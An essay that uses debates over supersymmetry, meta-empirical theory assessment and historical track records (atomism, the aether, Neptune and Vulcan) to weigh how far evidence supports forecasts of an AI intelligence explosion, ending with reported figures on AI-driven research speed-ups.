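In 1988 the physicists Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used naturalness to estimate how heavy the superpartners should be. They calculated an elasticity, the percentage by which the square of the weak scale changes when a parameter of the theory changes by 1 per cent. If they allowed elasticities of up to 10, superpartners that interact only through the weak force had to have masses of about 100 to 200 GeV, while those that interact through the strong force could be heavier than 1 TeV. They presented these limits as a way to test supersymmetry at low energies, and possibly to disprove it.

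The Large Hadron Collider has found no superpartners. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) summarises recent results from ATLAS, one of the collider's two largest experiments. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) reviews dozens of searches by the other, CMS. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) sets the newest limits on charginos, the charged partners of the W and Higgs bosons, and on sleptons, the partners of particles like the electron.

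| Superpartner | Ruled out up to about | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2.25 to 2.35 TeV | Greco; Sekmen |
| Squarks (partners of light quarks) | 1.7 TeV | Greco |
| Top squark | 1.2 to 1.45 TeV | Greco; Sekmen |
| Chargino | 1.1 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
| Slepton | 0.7 TeV | CMS Collaboration |

Most of these figures come from simplified models, in which only one or two kinds of superpartner matter and always decay in the same way. In *Supersymmetric model assumptions*, a Particle Data Group guide, Takahashi (2026) warns readers to treat such limits "with extreme care" because they may not apply to realistic theories.

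Limits on the gluino's mass can be too strong. If the gluino is only slightly heavier than the lightest superpartner, its decay releases little visible energy, and the limit drops to about 1.2 TeV, according to *LHC Run-3, Dark Matter and Supersymmetric Spectra in the Supersymmetric Pati-Salam Model* (2026). If R-parity is not conserved, the lightest superpartner itself decays, and experimenters have to look for different signs. For one model of this kind, *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) still rules out gluinos below 1.8 TeV.

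The limits can also be too weak. Agashe, Franceschini and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model*, point out that the usual squark limit of 1.7 to 1.8 TeV assumes an almost infinitely heavy gluino. But a heavy gluino makes squarks heavier too, through quantum effects, so in realistic theories the gluino can be at most two to three times as heavy as the squarks. A gluino of that mass increases squark production at the collider. If squarks were at 3 TeV and the gluino were twice as heavy, the collider would make more than 60 times as many squarks as the simplified model predicts. Agashe and colleagues, who include Giudice, therefore put the realistic squark limit at 2.6 to 3.0 TeV.

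So the collider has ruled out many kinds of superpartner up to between one and three TeV, if they decay in the ways experimenters looked for, but it has not ruled out supersymmetry. Sekmen reports that higgsinos, the partners of the Higgs field, remain well motivated up to about 1 TeV. In "split" supersymmetry, squarks and sleptons are far too heavy for the collider to produce, while some other superpartners are lighter. *Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026) describes versions with squarks at 5 to 8 TeV, which only a future, larger collider could test. Dawid and Wells note that the measured mass of the Higgs boson allows superpartners of up to about 1,000 TeV in typical versions.

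The three explanations fared differently. The forces still meet well enough if the superpartners are much heavier than 1 TeV, and a dark matter particle of 1 or 2 TeV could easily have escaped detection. Only the explanation of the gap required superpartners close to the weak scale. If their masses are 3 TeV, the rough formula that Dawid and Wells use implies a cancellation to about one part in 1,000. This is far better than one part in 10^34, but it is still the kind of coincidence that supersymmetry was supposed to remove.

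### The trouble with naturalness

Physicists disagree about how much such a coincidence matters. Calling a cancellation improbable requires a probability distribution for the numbers that cancel, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that nobody has one.

Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, separates three ideas called naturalness. A small number may be natural because a symmetry protects it, as one protects the electron's mass. A theory may be natural because its low-energy predictions do not depend on unknown high-energy physics. The third idea is the practice of calculating a sensitivity like Barbieri and Giudice's and rejecting theories in which it exceeds some limit. Profumo defends the first two but argues that the sensitivity does not measure improbability, because it depends on which parameters one treats as fundamental.

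Profumo also considers whether Dawid's criteria could justify trust in naturalness. Physicists who relied on it made successful predictions, including a limit on the mass of the charm quark. But these successes came from arguments about symmetry, so they don't support the numerical limits that led people to expect superpartners at the collider.

### How far should credence in supersymmetry fall?

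Rovelli thinks the failure to find superpartners, which string theory's supporters had expected, dramatically lowers the theory's probability by Bayesian standards. Dawid and Wells modeled how the evidence affects credence in supersymmetry itself. They include versions with superpartners up to around 1 TeV, or up to about 1,000 TeV for split supersymmetry.

Their model follows an optimist, a neutral physicist and a pessimist. The optimist and the neutral physicist think that one in 40 theories (0.025) that look as promising as supersymmetry turns out to be viable. They raise this to a starting credence of 0.1 because supersymmetry is elegant and has links to string theory and dark matter. The pessimist puts the proportion of viable theories at little more than 0.01 and raises it to a starting credence of 0.05. The starting credences for grand unification are half as large, at 0.05 and 0.025.

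The three also give different probabilities to unconceived alternatives, which are explanations that nobody has thought of. For coincidences such as the meeting of the forces, the optimist gives 0.0125, the neutral physicist 0.025 and the pessimist 0.05. These probabilities matter more than the size of the coincidence. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of an unknown explanation, it makes little difference whether the odds against chance are a thousand to one or a trillion to one.

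Four pieces of evidence were available before the collider: the particles fit the groups of grand unified theories, the forces nearly meet, there is a large gap between the energy scales, and nobody has seen a proton decay. After updating on these, the optimist has a credence of 0.82 in supersymmetry, the neutral physicist 0.69 and the pessimist 0.22. Most of the increase comes from grand unification, which works much better with superpartners.

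After the collider results, Dawid and Wells make three changes to the calculation. They drop the argument from the gap, because the surviving versions of supersymmetry do not explain it well. They add the absence of superpartners, with a probability of 0.5 if supersymmetry is right and 1 if it is wrong. They also add that the Higgs boson is lighter than 150 GeV. Supersymmetry nearly requires this, so they give a Higgs that light a probability of 0.9 under supersymmetry, 0.3 under the Standard Model alone and 0.6 under grand unification without supersymmetry.

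The table applies these changes one at a time. Dawid and Wells published the first and last columns, and repeating the calculation with their numbers gives the two in between.

| | Before the collider | Without the gap argument | After no superpartners | After the Higgs mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

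A fourth physicist, who doubts naturalness but otherwise agrees with the neutral one, goes from 0.63 to 0.54. This physicist's credence falls less because they gave the gap less weight from the start.

Dawid and Wells defend the small fall on grounds of consistency. Anyone who lowers their credence because the collider ruled out many possible superpartner masses should also raise it because supersymmetry correctly ruled out many possible Higgs masses. The Higgs mass makes a large difference in the table. Without it, the neutral physicist would end at 0.40 and the pessimist would lose more than half of their credence. Dawid and Wells acknowledge that several other theories also require a light Higgs boson, and allow a probability of 0.1 for such explanations.

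The other important number is the 0.5 probability of finding no superpartners if supersymmetry is right. Dawid and Wells chose it by treating split supersymmetry as equally probable as the other versions. It implies that before the collider started, even the optimist saw only a 0.41 chance that it would find superpartners. Yet they write that a considerable share of physicists had thought a discovery likely. Someone who had expected the collider to find superpartners with probability 0.9 if supersymmetry was right should use 0.1 instead. With that one change, the final credences are about 0.23 for the optimist, 0.19 for the neutral physicist and 0.05 for the pessimist.

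The small fall in credence is therefore a reasonable defence of supersymmetry as a broad idea, for people who never expected much from the collider, but it does little to justify the confidence that many physicists had. If finding nothing lowers credence in a theory so little, the theory had not predicted much about what experimenters would find. The final credences also depend on grand unification. The optimist and the neutral physicist give it a credence above 0.8, although no experiment has confirmed it.

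The case of supersymmetry suggests that unexpected coherence can support a broad idea without showing where or how soon its effects will appear. This seriously limits how well the criterion can support the explosion claim, which is about what will happen within months or a few years.

### Economic growth as an unexpected success

The self-improvement argument has one good candidate for an unplanned success. The growth equation that modellers use for AI, with an exponent above 1, also seems to fit growth over most of human history.

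Kremer made the case in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that before the industrial age, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, because populations grew until food became scarce again. He also assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something useful, however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so technology improves at twice the percentage rate, and so does the population's growth. If p is the population and c is a constant, this gives

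dp/dt = cp^2

This is the growth equation with r = 2. By this rule, if 200 million people increase by 0.1 per cent a year, 2 billion people should increase by 1 per cent a year.

Kremer also had a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further. By about 1500, the regions ranked in order of size on both technology and population density, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania last.

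The fit looks unplanned, given the order of the work. Good derived his argument from a definition in 1965, without economic data. Solomonoff's 1985 model of AIs that design faster chips also corresponds to r = 2, the exponent Kremer arrived at eight years later.

But the models people now use to estimate r for AI don't have this independence. They start from the equation Jones developed to explain economic growth, and economists in that tradition were already trying to account for the facts that interested Kremer, so we should expect the equation to fit economic growth. At most, the coincidence supports the older, vaguer versions of the argument.

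The fit to economic history is weaker support than the successes of supersymmetry. The same superpartners were supposed to make the forces meet, supply the dark matter and protect the Higgs mass, so finding them would have borne on all three explanations. Ancient population growth involved no AI and shares only the form of an equation with AI self-improvement, just as radioactive decay and a cooling cup of coffee both follow an exponential curve. A growth rate that rises with size will appear wherever a process feeds back on itself strongly enough, which is the kind of general principle that Oriti had in mind. The fit also does not determine the value of r for AI research.

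Kremer's work suggests that, over a very long period, a growing supply of inventors more than made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That is evidence against the view that diminishing returns always dominate. But what happened among farmers is only weak evidence about what will happen in software. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in the acceleration claim, and thinks that history would show accelerating growth with probability 0.7 if the claim is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. Learning that growth did accelerate raises their credence only to about 0.23.

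### Disputes over the historical data

How well the equation fits is also uncertain. Nobody counted the world's population before modern times, so the figures for early periods are educated guesses from sparse evidence. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these data are too unreliable to establish that growth rates rose smoothly with the size of the population or economy.

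History may instead contain a few separate jumps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that the world economy has passed through a series of exponential phases, based on hunting, farming and industry, each much faster than the last. Growth is steady within each phase, and r is 1 except during the transitions. With noisy data, it is hard to distinguish a smooth curve from two or three jumps. A history of jumps would give no reason to expect that a small improvement in AI will speed up the next one.

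Recent data are much better, and they don't show the same acceleration. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s but now grows by less than 1 per cent, although there are more than twice as many people. Families became richer and had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more inventors. Supporters of the self-improvement argument can reply that AI would restore this link, because a company with better technology can run more AI researchers. This plausibly explains why acceleration stopped and how it might start again. But it assumes that AI systems can replace human inventors, and economic history cannot be evidence for that assumption.

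### Why faster AI research is ordinary evidence

AI systems have already sped up some AI research. The feedback claim predicts this, so it is not another unexpected success in Dawid's sense. A measured speed-up confirms the claim in the ordinary way, as the discovery of a squark would confirm supersymmetry. Counting the same speed-up again as unexpected coherence would give it too much weight.

A speed-up is much weaker evidence for the acceleration claim, because people who expect diminishing returns or bottlenecks also expect AI to help with research at first. If a speed-up has a probability of 0.95 under the acceleration claim and 0.9 under its rivals, observing one raises credence in that claim only from 0.2 to 0.21.

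## Track records and the choice of comparison class

A theory may gain support from how similar theories have fared, even if its own unplanned successes add little. People reason this way whenever they trust a thermometer because its earlier readings were right. In *Tracking Track Records*, the philosopher Lipton calls this second-order induction, because it uses experience to judge a way of learning from experience.

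Dawid's meta-inductive argument bases trust in a new theory on the record of earlier theories in the field that met the same conditions. If one of those conditions is that scientists searched hard for alternatives and found none, the record can also show how far to trust the no-alternatives argument.

### From a success rate to a starting credence

The no-alternatives theorem requires a starting probability that a theory has no alternatives, and scientists may disagree widely about it. Dawid and colleagues sketch how a field's track record could supply one. Frequent success in a field suggests that its theories have few alternatives, and scientists can start from that when they assess a new theory in that field. Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes method.

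Suppose physicists have tested 20 theories in a field, and 12 passed. As in the earlier worked example, a new theory is viable with probability 0.9 if it has no alternatives and 0.17 if it has five. For the starting credence to match the success rate of 0.6, the probability of no alternatives has to be 0.59, because 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.17 = 0.60. If a search then finds no alternatives, the credence rises to 0.73.

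But the new theory also belongs to narrower classes, which may have different success rates:

| Comparison class | Passed | Starting credence | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All theories in the field | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Theories that use the same mathematics | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Theories about energies far beyond earlier experiments | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The theory belongs to all three classes, and the failed search is the same in each row, but the final credence ranges from 0.23 to 0.82.

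Hetzroni, in *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, compares this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Hetzroni argues that scientists face a real version of this puzzle when they classify past successes, because the evidence is always compatible with more than one classification. He prefers classes based on how scientists used evidence to build their theories, or on a plausible hypothesis about nature, over classes based on human concepts. By that standard, "theories that eminent physicists admired" would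 be a poor class.

In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, the philosopher of physics Wolf (2023) finds the meta-inductive argument most convincing when well-tested theories strongly imply the new one on grounds of consistency, as they did with the Higgs mechanism. Cosmic inflation, the hypothesis that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, explains several puzzles well, but the established theories do not require it, so Wolf thinks their success gives it little support.

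Even if the comparison class is well chosen, one theory's success may not be evidence that another will succeed. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Boge, who asks whether the moderate success of some weather forecasters in ancient Greece is a reason to expect the same of an unknown forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström does not think this rules out using success rates, but he accepts that people must make difficult decisions about what counts as a theory, a success and a field. He adds that a rough range for the success rate may often be enough.

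### Is the argument idle?

Wolf also reports an objection by the philosopher Chall, who thinks the meta-inductive argument adds no independent support. A theory that replaces another has to reproduce its predecessor's successful predictions. Those successes are already ordinary evidence for the new theory, so anyone who adds them again as a track record counts them twice.

Dawid replies that the two kinds of evidence differ. The old theory predicts the results of particular experiments, but neither it nor its successor predicts that research in the field will keep succeeding.

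An example supports him. Suppose nine of the ten theories tested in a field have passed. The new theory must agree with the data from those tests, but so must every serious rival, including those nobody has thought of. So the data cannot favour the new theory over its rivals. But the success rate is evidence about how many such rivals there are, because if there were usually many, scientists would probably have picked a wrong theory more than once in ten attempts. Chall's warning still applies to people whose starting credence already reflects the field's success, because they would count the success rate twice if they raised their credence again on account of it.

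### Atomism

In 1808 the chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of identical atoms, which explained why elements combine in fixed proportions. Physicists later used atoms to explain something different, the behavior of gases. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell treated a gas as moving particles and calculated that a thin gas should resist flow as strongly as a dense one. The result surprised him, but experiments confirmed it.

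The theory also had a serious failure, since it gave the wrong figures for how much heat common gases absorb. Sceptics such as the physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought atoms were at best a useful fiction.

In 1905 Einstein calculated how far molecules should jostle a tiny particle floating in water. Jean Perrin's measurements from 1908 onward agreed with the theory. Perrin also compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. These methods used phenomena as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and they gave similar answers. Ostwald, who had doubted that atoms exist, came to accept that they do.

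Nobody had seen an atom, however, and the measurements alone could not rule out theories nobody had thought of. In *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, Dawid (2020) links this episode to a change in physicists' views. The prevalent view in the nineteenth century was that nobody could "discover" an unobservable object, but by the early twentieth century physicists thought they could. Dawid argues that they had implicitly begun to count meta-empirical reasoning as part of confirmation.

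Atomism is therefore a success for unexpected coherence, though confirmation took a century and the details changed a great deal. Dalton, for example, thought atoms were indivisible.

### The luminiferous aether

Light behaves like a wave, and every other wave known to nineteenth-century physicists needed a medium to travel through. They therefore supposed that light had one too, the aether, which filled all of space. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so careful experiments with light should have revealed the Earth's motion through the aether.

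Early attempts found nothing. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained this by assuming that a moving transparent material drags light along at a fraction of its own speed. The fraction is 1 − 1/N², where N is the factor by which the material slows light, and for water it is about 0.43. Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water in 1851, and his result was within 14 per cent of Fresnel's prediction.

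In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along the direction of the Earth's motion with light travelling across it. Fresnel's theory predicted a small difference, but they found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the aether and explained the result by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. Henri Poincaré improved Lorentz's theory, and in 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity did without the aether.

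*The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory* (Nowry, 2024) argues that Dawid's three criteria would have supported the aether as strongly as they support string theory. Maxwell's theory had united electricity, magnetism and light, and it had no rivals when physicists accepted it. Lorentz's version provided a basis for Fresnel's formula and later helped make sense of measurements of the mass of fast-moving electrons, though he had designed it for neither purpose.

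Nowry imagines a world in which experiments became impossible before Michelson and Morley did theirs. Physicists there could have used Dawid's reasoning to defend Fresnel's model indefinitely, even though the model implies a separate aether for every colour of light. It implies this because materials slow different colours by different amounts.

Dawid concedes that successful theories have included mistaken concepts such as the aether. He attributes the aether theories' success to one part, their wave equation, and argues that the parts of string theory are too tightly connected for anyone to separate a correct one from a mistaken one. Nowry replies that before Einstein, nobody could see how to remove the aether either.

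Nowry argues in detail for coherence but says less about the lack of rivals. His history includes several competing models, in which the Earth drags all of the aether, some of it or none. But all of them assumed a medium, and physicists knew of no good alternative to one. At this level of generality, the no-alternatives argument succeeded for the Higgs boson but failed for the aether, so making a claim more general does not make the argument safe.

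Poincaré's theory, Nowry's main example, is a less clear failure. It agrees with special relativity about the behaviour of light and of moving clocks and rulers, and Dawid and colleagues count theories with identical predictions as one theory. The two theories did differ, since Poincaré did not accept that mass and energy are equivalent. Still, much of his theory was viable in Dawid's sense, even though nothing in nature corresponded to the aether. Fresnel's aether theory is a better example of a failure because it implied an effect that Michelson and Morley did not find.

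### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the laws were right and worked out where an unseen planet must be to cause the deviation. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position.

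In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws allowed. He again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Several people said they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the whole discrepancy, about a hundredth of a degree per century, without an extra planet.

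The comparison is very close, because the same astronomer applied the same method and the same laws only 13 years later. For someone who starts with no opinion about a method's success rate, a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that it will work next time as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. Based on Neptune alone, the rule would have given the Vulcan prediction a 2/3 probability of being right.

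The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Underdetermination at the frontier* that nobody could know in advance whether to add a planet or change the laws. In hindsight, the relevant difference is that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where gravity is strongest. The earlier successes fitted "Newton's laws hold everywhere" and "Newton's laws hold where gravity is weak" equally well, much as the emeralds fitted both green and grue. But astronomers had little reason to distinguish strong gravity from weak gravity before they had a better theory.

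The table lists these cases with four others. Wolf discusses gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that follow from general relativity, as another arguably successful case of meta-inductive reasoning.

| Theory or prediction | Grounds for trust | Outcome | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms (1808) | Explained chemical proportions, then the behaviour of gases | Perrin's measurements supported it from 1908 | 100 |
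| Fresnel's aether (1818) | No known way for light to travel without a medium; explained earlier experiments | Michelson and Morley found no sign of the predicted effect in 1887 | 69 |
| Neptune (1846) | Record of Newton's laws | Galle found it in 1846 | Under 1 |
| Vulcan (1859) | Record of Newton's laws, including Neptune | Nobody found it; general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 | 56 |
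| Gravitational waves (1916) | Followed from general relativity, which passed other tests | Physicists detected them in 2015 | 99 |
| Higgs mechanism (1964) | No known alternative; part of a well-tested theory | CERN found the boson in 2012 | 48 |
| Proton lifetime of about 10^30 years (1981) | Known particles fit grand unified theories neatly | Experimenters saw no decays by 1983 | 2 |
| Superpartners near the weak scale (1988) | Seemed to explain three separate problems | The Large Hadron Collider had found none by 2026 | 38 so far |

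Half of the eight predictions succeeded. Wolf's test sorts them into two groups of four. An established theory seemed to require Neptune, Vulcan, gravitational waves and the Higgs mechanism, and all but Vulcan exist. Physicists trusted the other four mainly for what they explained, and of those only atoms exist. This fits Wolf's view, but eight cases are too few to establish it, and someone else might classify them differently.

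### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

These cases are also famous partly because of how they ended. Suppose physicists trusted 20 theories on meta-empirical grounds, and 5 succeeded. If historians remember all 5 successes but only 5 of the 15 failures, the success rate looks like 50 per cent when it is 25 per cent.

Nowry suspects that something like this happened in particle physics. In the field's early decades, theorists proposed many ideas that had no rivals at the time, and experimenters soon refuted them. Few people remember those ideas now, but everyone in the field knows the Standard Model, which Dawid uses as a main example of his criteria at work. Because the Standard Model helped to suggest those criteria, its success is not an independent test of them.

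Failures matter because they determine how much it means for a theory to pass the criteria. Nowry illustrates this with assumed numbers. One theory in ten succeeds, every successful theory meets Dawid's criteria, and a quarter of the failures meet them too. A theory that meets them then succeeds with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.31

If half of all theories succeeded, the same criteria would give a probability of 0.8. Nobody knows the true numbers. The philosophers Magnus and Callender, whom Nyström cites, think it is impossible to count or even fairly sample all the theories scientists have considered.

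People who look for failures can also bias the record. Nowry chose the aether knowing it had failed, just as defenders of meta-empirical reasoning can choose the Higgs boson knowing it exists. A fair test would list the trusted theories before anyone knew the results and then count all of them. The statistical checks that Rovelli admires in medicine work because doctors also count the patients who did not recover.

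### Earlier forecasts of advanced AI

The self-improvement argument belongs to several comparison classes, and the most obvious is earlier forecasts about very capable machines. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

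Simon and Good were wrong about their dates, and the thirty years Vinge predicted ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people at everything. Vinge also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, and that date has not arrived. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including those from people who understand the argument well.

This track record is much weaker evidence against the explosion claim, because the forecasts were about when machines would reach or exceed human ability, and the explosion claim is about what happens after they do. A forecaster could be wrong about the date and still be right about what follows.

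The deadlines for several recent forecasts have not passed either. Elsiejang1 quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might totally fail to reach this goal.

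### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a better-known dispute about comparison classes online in late 2008. They published it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They used "foom" to mean an AI system very quickly improving its own abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that such "storms" of mutual improvement have happened many times but usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

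Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, though Hanson thought conditions for a takeoff could hardly have been better. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

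Hanson did not rule out another large jump in growth, though he thought it was more likely to come from computer simulations of human brains. But he expected the gains to spread across many competitors, because information had leaked much more easily during the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to far surpass everything else within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He emphasised "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools helped the people who designed tools, but an AI system could improve the designer itself.

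Estimates from Laplace's rule depend heavily on the comparison class. If history contains 100 storms of mutual improvement and three of them changed the world economy, the next one has a probability of about 0.04 of doing so. If the right class contains only changes in intelligence itself, and human brains are its one member, the probability is 2/3. That figure is very unstable, since a single failure would lower it to 1/2. Hanson's class has more members, but they may resemble AI less. Even his three successes are weak support for the explosion claim, because farming and industry took far longer than a few years to transform the world.

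Events since 2008 have favoured Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. AI companies have improved their systems through many small advances, and several companies have systems of similar ability, which fits Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky's favour, machine learning has advanced much further than brain simulation. His central prediction remains untested, because it concerns AI systems that can improve themselves with little human help.

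### Extrapolations and barriers that fell

Forecasters who extended a trend have often done better than those who reasoned from what machines could not yet do. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of chess programs to predict that a computer would beat the world champion by about 2000. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. That same year, an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

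A more recent barrier fell faster still. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

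This record is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will be stuck for decades at a particular task, especially one with checkable answers, so it weakens bottleneck arguments that rely on such a task. But it is weak evidence that progress will accelerate. A steady exponential trend would also pass one barrier after another, and these advances happened while people directed the research and computing power grew. Someone who extends a steady trend is predicting that the growth rate will not change.

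AI can also overcome a barrier without the consequences people expected. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Today's AI systems are far more general, but Hofstadter's mistake shows why success at one hard task may be poor evidence of ability at others.

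Lists of barriers AI has overcome are also selective, because they leave out cases where AI took longer than people expected. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

### Self-reinforcing technologies that levelled off

Technologies that helped to improve themselves form another natural comparison class. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which supplied fuel for more engines, and steam power later helped to make the iron and machine tools for better ones. The first engines converted less than 1 per cent of the energy in coal into useful work. The best modern steam power stations convert a little under 50 per cent, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve.

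Engineers have also long used computers to design faster computers. The processor in IBM's 1981 personal computer ran at 4.77 million cycles per second. By 2004 Intel was selling one that ran at 3.8 billion, about 800 times as fast. Heat then limited further increases, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 billion.

These cases support the view that self-reinforcing growth eventually meets a limit, which few people deny. They are weaker evidence that the limit comes early. Clock speed rose 800-fold before it stalled, and chipmakers then kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip. An 800-fold rise in AI ability, on a measure that mattered, might be enough for an explosion. But steam engines took more than two centuries to make most of their gains, and clock speeds took over two decades. If AI belongs in this class, no other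 member made its gains in the "months or a few years" that the explosion claim requires.

### Does AI forecasting have a usable record?

Dawid and colleagues think the no-alternatives argument could in principle support philosophical theories. But they recognise that these theories have no record of empirical tests, so nobody can use data to estimate how strong the argument is. Their reasoning also applies to any other field without such a record.

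AI forecasting has a track record for some kinds of claim. People have made many dated predictions about chess, Go and benchmark scores, and anyone can check how they turned out. A researcher could use those results to estimate how much to trust a forecast for the next year or two.

The explosion claim has no such record, because nobody has yet tested a prediction about what happens after AI systems take over AI research. A success rate has to come from another class, such as economic growth, tool-making or benchmark forecasts. This makes predicting an explosion closer to philosophy than to particle physics, because someone has to judge whether those classes are similar enough, and Hetzroni thinks evidence cannot settle that kind of judgement.

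The meta-inductive argument also relies on past successes being a sign that there are few alternatives. Successful forecasts of benchmark trends are not such a sign, because a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and an S-curve that has not yet begun to flatten could all have predicted the following year's score quite well.

More data may not resolve the disagreement soon. Elsiejang1 quotes a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop about AI research automation. The participants found that it would be hard to use evidence to settle in advance whether AI will progress rapidly to superintelligence or plateau. People who expect rapid progress can call the obstacle behind any failure temporary, as many earlier ones were, while sceptics can reply to any success that the automated tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

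Nyström points out that when a field keeps testing new theories, people who started with different opinions should eventually agree on its success rate. An intelligence explosion might happen only once, which would leave no series of tests. But researchers can build a record for smaller claims. Before releasing an AI system, they could write down how much they expect it to speed up a specific part of AI research, then publish every result, including the failures.

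## What has been measured of the feedback loop

Of the three claims, only the feedback claim has direct evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 Georgetown University workshop on AI research automation. An employee of a leading AI company said there that he was using AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

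Nobody has yet observed AI progress keep speeding up while computing power and human labour stayed fixed, so the acceleration claim depends on estimates from indirect data. The explosion claim is about systems that nobody has built. An August 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but treated how much acceleration would follow as an open question.

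### Speed-ups that companies and surveys report

Some of the published figures are people's own estimates of how much faster they work, some count code or computing power, and very few concern the overall pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues collected the METR, Anthropic and OpenAI figures in this table.

| What the figure measures | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain (METR survey, May 2026) | 1.4 to 2 times |
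| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their productivity gain (April 2026) | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding tools, six months to July 2026 | 100 times |
| Google DeepMind's index of its own models' capabilities (October 2026) | Steady growth |

Self-reports probably overstate the gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure very likely does. People often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an engineer uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of four, but the chart wasn't worth four hours of work, the engineer has not saved three hours.

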